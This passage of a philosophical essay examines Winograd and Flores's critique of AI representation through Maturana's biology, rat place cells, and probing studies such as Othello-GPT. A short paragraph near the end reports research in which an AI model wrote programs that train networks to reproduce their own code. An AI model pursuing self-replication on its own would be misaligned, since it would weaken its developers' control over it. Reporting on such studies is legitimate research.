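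Rats do seem to have something of this sort. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers later found that these place cells also fire in rapid sequences while the rat is elsewhere or asleep. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) recorded such sequences in an arena two metres square with thirty-six food wells. In each session one well served as "home", and the rats had to keep returning to it from wherever they had last found food. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in the order they would fire along a path to the home well. The sequences predicted the route the rat then took, even when the combination of start and goal was new to it.

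Decoding these sequences takes an observer with a plan of the arena, as Maturana would insist, but the activity also affects the rat's behaviour. While rats were learning a W-shaped maze, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs. The rats became worse at choosing the next outer arm, which depended on remembering the one they had just visited, but not at returning to the centre. Since the sequences concern places where the rat is not, and are useful only if their order fits the arena, this impairment is good evidence against the conclusion that representations exist only in an observer's description. It is compatible with the milder conclusion about ordinary action, since the rats could still find their way back to the centre.

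### The dispute among researchers

*Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book in 1987, by André Vellino, by Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow, by Lucy Suchman and by William Clancey, together with a response from Winograd and Flores. Suchman, an anthropologist, was sympathetic to part of their case, and argued in her own work that people use plans as a resource while acting and do not simply carry them out. Although Clancey built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, he found much of the book's argument convincing. An early version of his review, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (Clancey, 1986), has the subtitle "a favorable interpretation". He thought, however, that Winograd and Flores understated the part representations play when people reflect before acting.

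Winograd and Flores answered the reviewers with their own theory of language. They argued that how a listener understands an utterance depends on the listener's background, so reviewers with different backgrounds had naturally read the book differently. This may well explain why the reviewers disagreed, but it does not help decide which of them had understood the book correctly, and it does not answer the objection about reference.

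O'Malley was harsher about the book's treatment of its opponents. She thought Winograd and Flores had caricatured research on natural language by attributing to it the naive theory that meaning is simply correspondence with the world. The charge is partly fair. SHRDLU shows that some research did assume such a theory, but a researcher could hold that words refer without believing that every sentence has a meaning independent of its context. She still found Maturana's advice to study how mental processes develop, instead of taking snapshots of behaviour, useful.

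The argument returned in 1993, when Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended symbolic theories against "situated action", a movement that stressed how closely behaviour depends on its immediate circumstances. They held that symbol systems could account for everything the movement had described. In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) replied that they had made a category error. He distinguished first-person representations, such as drawings and sentences, which people make and interpret themselves, from third-person ones, such as the mapping a neurobiologist finds between a sensory surface and a part of the brain. A scientist can read a stretch of DNA as a code for an animal's traits, but the animal does not read it. Clancey thought that calling both kinds of representation symbols hides what people do when they represent something.

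Clancey did not deny that symbolic models can describe and even predict behaviour, but he argued that a successful model need not be a copy of anything stored in the brain. He proposed that perceiving and moving arise together, and that the brain forms the necessary connections anew during each activity, under the influence of earlier ones. Much of this resembles Maturana's account of memory, though Clancey drew mainly on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. He also allowed that people can represent things privately, as when they visualize a scene.

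Markman and Dietrich's *In Defense of Representation* concludes that critics like these object to particular properties of representations but still accept internal states that carry information and mediate thought. Maturana also rejected the word "information", but he described states of neural activity that embody past interactions and alter later behaviour, which are similar to the states Markman and Dietrich describe. Such states do not fit clearly on either side of Clancey's distinction. The activity of a rat's place cells is not a first-person representation, because the rat does not look at the cells as a person looks at a street map. But it is also more than a mapping in a scientist's notebook, because the rat's choices depend on it.

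## What the argument shows about computers

Maturana denied that a frog contains representations. An AI program of 1986 did contain them, because people had written them into it, so Winograd and Flores could not apply his argument to computers unchanged. They argued that the symbols in a program refer to things in the world for the people who write and use it, but not for the program itself.

### The programmer's world

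A programmer of the period who wanted to write a program to diagnose infections first had to decide what the program would reason about, which properties each thing could have and which rules connected them. Winograd had defined the contents of SHRDLU's tabletop in the same way. Riegler, in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German essay on the book, points out that only the programmer can interpret such symbols, so the program fails when it meets an alternative the programmer did not foresee. The programmer can divide the cases more finely, but each new case has its own ambiguities. Riegler cites a later article by Winograd for the figure that typical expert systems had several thousand rules but reached the right diagnosis only three times in four.

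The book's seventh chapter also discusses programs whose apparent subject nobody chose. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) retell the example in *From Maps to Metabolism*, in which programmers found that treating the contents of a computer's storage cells as screen coordinates sometimes produced regular patterns. One program drew circles, although the idea of a circle had played no part in its design. Winograd and Flores remark that such a description is given by "some observer after the fact, rather than by its designer". Whether designer or observer, a person supplies the meaning, which is Maturana's point about the observer applied to machines.

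Winograd and Flores concluded that computers programmed in this way do not understand language. People understand one another against a background of assumptions that they have mostly never put into words. As O'Malley summarizes the argument, a computer has only as much of this background as someone has put into words and built into the program, and that work never ends. They therefore saw little future in natural language understanding or machine translation.

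Winograd and Flores did not rule out more human-like cognition in computers. In Mingers's paraphrase, it would need a system "capable of significant structural change", which developed its own distinctions through a history of interactions in a domain that mattered to its own operation. Their more modest advice to designers, quoted by O'Malley, was that the most successful designs are "in alignment" with the fundamental structure of a domain and allow it to change, rather than trying to model it fully. A hospital booking system allows for such change if the nurses can add a kind of appointment that nobody had thought of.

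### What separates a brain from a machine

This argument works only if organisms and computers differ in some way that bears on understanding. Structure determination cannot be that difference, because computers are structure-determined too. Mingers gives an example, although he meant it only to illustrate how nervous systems work. Tapping the monitor of his desktop computer does nothing, and the effect of pressing a key depends on the program and its current state. People say that they save a file by pressing certain keys, but the keystrokes only trigger what the machine's structure allows. Such a computer can still hold a record of a patient's temperature, and that record can be wrong. If the record represents the temperature only for the hospital staff, something other than structure determination must explain why.

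Plasticity is a better candidate. According to Mingers, learning changes mainly how individual neurons and their synapses respond, and much less which neurons connect to which. Today's neural networks learn in a broadly similar way. Engineers fix the layout of the connections, and an automatic procedure adjusts their strengths, called weights, to reduce the errors in the network's output. Machines could adjust themselves long before 1986. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s tuned the importance it gave to various features of the board, but Samuel had supplied the list of features. A language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, gets no such list. So plasticity does separate SHRDLU from a brain, but it doesn't separate a brain from a network in training. (After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, though its activity still depends on the conversation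 so far.)

Such a network also has a history, since each adjustment depends on the network's current weights and alters the effect of the next example. It is harder to say whether this history amounts to structural coupling. A frog's movements affect what it sees next, but a network's predictions do not change the text it is predicting. Networks that learn by acting, for instance by writing programs and running them, are more like the frog. Maturana's organisms can also lose their organization and die, while a network with useless weights is still a network until an engineer deletes it. This makes it hard to see how anything in training could matter to the network's own operation, as the book's condition requires.

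Perhaps machines need a body, since a model that has learned only from text resembles the kitten that rode in the basket and never learned to guide itself by sight. But factory robots already had bodies in 1986, and their controllers were as much a designer's work as any expert system. Bishop and Nasuto argue that sensors and motors don't solve the problem, because the sensors turn light or heat into numbers under a scheme chosen by an engineer, and the controller handles only the numbers. Their objection would also apply to frogs. As Maturana insisted, a frog's retina turns light into nerve impulses before the brain can respond to it, so conversion at the senses cannot by itself rule out understanding.

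Self-production most clearly separates living things from computers. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, judges that language models "come close" to the autopoietic definition of life, since they already write code and training data for other models. As files, they also have a boundary, though they do not build it themselves. This judgment seems generous, because a cell makes the enzymes that keep it going, while a model makes neither its chips nor its electricity. In reply to a similar complaint, Hintze argues that no organism builds itself unaided and that viruses borrow even the machinery they use to reproduce. That reply works for reproduction, which Hintze went on to study, but it does not show that a model continually maintains itself, since its file can lie untouched on a disk for years.

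Self-production therefore does distinguish frogs from present machines, but its relevance to understanding needs an argument, because the nervous system does not produce itself either. Bishop and Nasuto argue that hunger, pain and the need to stay alive give an organism a stake in its situation, and that nothing has significance for a system without such a stake. They cite an experiment in which Nasuto and others used rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes to control a robot. The living tissue received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back motor commands, but it showed no sign of agency, which Bishop and Nasuto attribute to the lack of a whole metabolizing body. The experiment cannot show that this was the cause, because the culture also lacked the size and wiring of a rat's brain and had not gone through a rat's development.

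### Models that no programmer wrote

Winograd programmed SHRDLU's representations himself, but researchers have to look for representations in a trained network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The training data was about twenty million randomly generated legal games, recorded only as lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% for an untrained copy.

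Li and colleagues then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly 26% for probes applied to an untrained network. Because a successful probe shows only that the activity carries information about the board, they also altered the activity mid-game until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves then mostly fitted the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce, which makes it unlikely that the network was reproducing games from its training data.

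Researchers have since found comparable states in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity associated with Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that the same model tracks how many characters it has written on a line to break the line at the right width. Different features respond to different ranges of the count, and the researchers compared these features to a rat's place cells.

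Learned models can also be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained nonexistent streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Good performance on familiar journeys therefore does not show that a network has an accurate map.

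Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) that sufficiently general success does require an accurate model. Their proof concerns an agent that can see the full state of its environment, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent is given goals that take many steps, and its chance of achieving each one must be within a fixed proportion of the best achievable.

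The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a light with some unknown probability *p*. An experimenter asks the agent to pull the lever *n* times and choose one of two goals, seeing the light at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first action has to show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by *n*, is an estimate of *p*. Repeating this for every state and action yields the probabilities for the whole environment, and the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

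Richens and colleagues also showed that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need not contain such a model. Maturana's frog, which snaps at any small dark thing that passes, may be an agent of this kind, so the proof may not apply to it. The proof also concerns what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and does not identify any internal state as the model. The Othello experiment did identify such a state, though only in a toy world.

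### Refutation or coupling

On one reading, these findings refute the denial of representation. Othello-GPT satisfies the premises of Maturana's argument about as well as a frog does. Its structure determines how it responds to each move in a game, training selected that structure, and only an observer who knows about the board can see that the network's internal activity matches it. By Maturana's reasoning, the match should then exist only in the observer's description, not in the network's mechanism. But when researchers alter that activity to match a different board, the network's moves change as they would if the board itself had changed. In this case, researchers could test the inference that a match seen only by an observer plays no part in the mechanism, and the inference failed.

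Maturana could accept all these experiments and interpret them differently. He could say that training is a form of coupling that left the network with a structure that fits the games, and that the researchers, who could see the boards, trained a probe to translate the network's activity into their own terms. Bishop and Nasuto defend a general version of this view with the example of a logic gate that puts out five volts only when both its inputs are at five volts. The gate computes "and" if five volts means "true", but "or" if zero volts means "true". They infer that what a machine computes always depends on an observer's interpretation.

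The example shows that the labels are a matter of choice, but not that the structure under them is. Bishop and Nasuto note that fewer descriptions remain consistent as a system grows more complex. If researchers renamed every voltage in Othello-GPT, changing the activity for one square would still change the same moves. The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Maturana separated the history that produces a structure from how it operates now. Coupling may explain how the network came to have a model of the board, while the model explains how it picks its next move.

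Whether such a state is a representation for the network is still disputed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) sets a demanding standard: the state must be directed at something, the system must use it in a way that depends on what it is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organization, not just to an observer. Othello-GPT arguably meets the first two conditions. It is doubtful that it meets the third, because after the researchers flipped a disc, the network went on predicting moves for a board that was not there, and nothing in it registered a mistake. An error signal did correct the network during training, but engineers supplied that signal, whereas a frog that misses a fly goes hungry without anyone's intervention.

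None of this limits what the systems can do. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code for Hintze's study and ran every experiment, with Hintze giving it instructions and checking the results. One of its programs, 1,791 bytes long, trains a small network to reproduce the program's own text, which can then train another network. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 copies were exact. Hintze also put the task to nine leading models, and five of them wrote a program that worked. (Opus 5.5 was among the nine, but its provider's content filter blocked the request.)

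Winograd and Flores did not expect machines to get this far with language or programming. They were probably right that nobody could write down the whole background of human talk as rules, but neural networks acquired much of it from text without anyone having to do so. Machine translation, for which the book held out little hope, is now routine. These successes don't settle whether the systems understand what they produce. Bishop and Nasuto, whose main subject is consciousness, would say that the systems do not, though they allow that an artificial system with the right physical organization might one day be conscious.

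### Winograd's later view

Winograd has returned to the question several times since language models became popular. In *The AI We Deserve*, the technology critic Morozov (2024) asked what AI might have become without the pressures of the Cold War. Winograd replied in the same *Boston Review* forum with a short essay, "Machines of Caring Grace". He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", and argues that this is as true of language models as of the rule-based programs Haugeland had in mind. Winograd sees care as a foundation of human meaning, not a kind of intelligence. He compares AI to a bureaucracy, where a clerk may understand why someone's case is unusual and still have to apply the rule.

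His talks continue this theme. SSIR's *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025) announced a session on how the book's arguments against representation hold up for deep learning, and described current methods as "fundamentally disconnected from human concerns and meaning". In *What's up with AI*, the slides for a talk that October, Winograd (2025) lists ten things that might separate people from computers, including consciousness and autonomy, and adds an eleventh, care. He also doubts that engineers can align AI with general human values, because they would have to assume that people can state what matters to them once and for all. This extends the earlier argument about the unspoken background to values.

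Winograd told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense", but that people should keep it out of places where human care is what matters. According to the abstract of his Stanford talk of 20 February 2026, which Jellinek (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, language models have "no real understanding or intention" but can still be useful if people always provide the care.

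The 2024 essay does not mention Maturana, and its case does not depend on whether networks contain models. A network could have a perfect model of the Othello board and not care whether it wins. Winograd's appeal to care is closest to the last part of the book's condition, that the domain should matter to the system's own operation. As a test of understanding, though, care is open to the objection that a translator bored by a washing-machine manual can still understand it. Winograd could answer that the translator cares about other things, such as being paid, and that a being that cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one meaning of a sentence to another. That may be true of people, but a trained network regularly picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word, whether or not it cares about anything.
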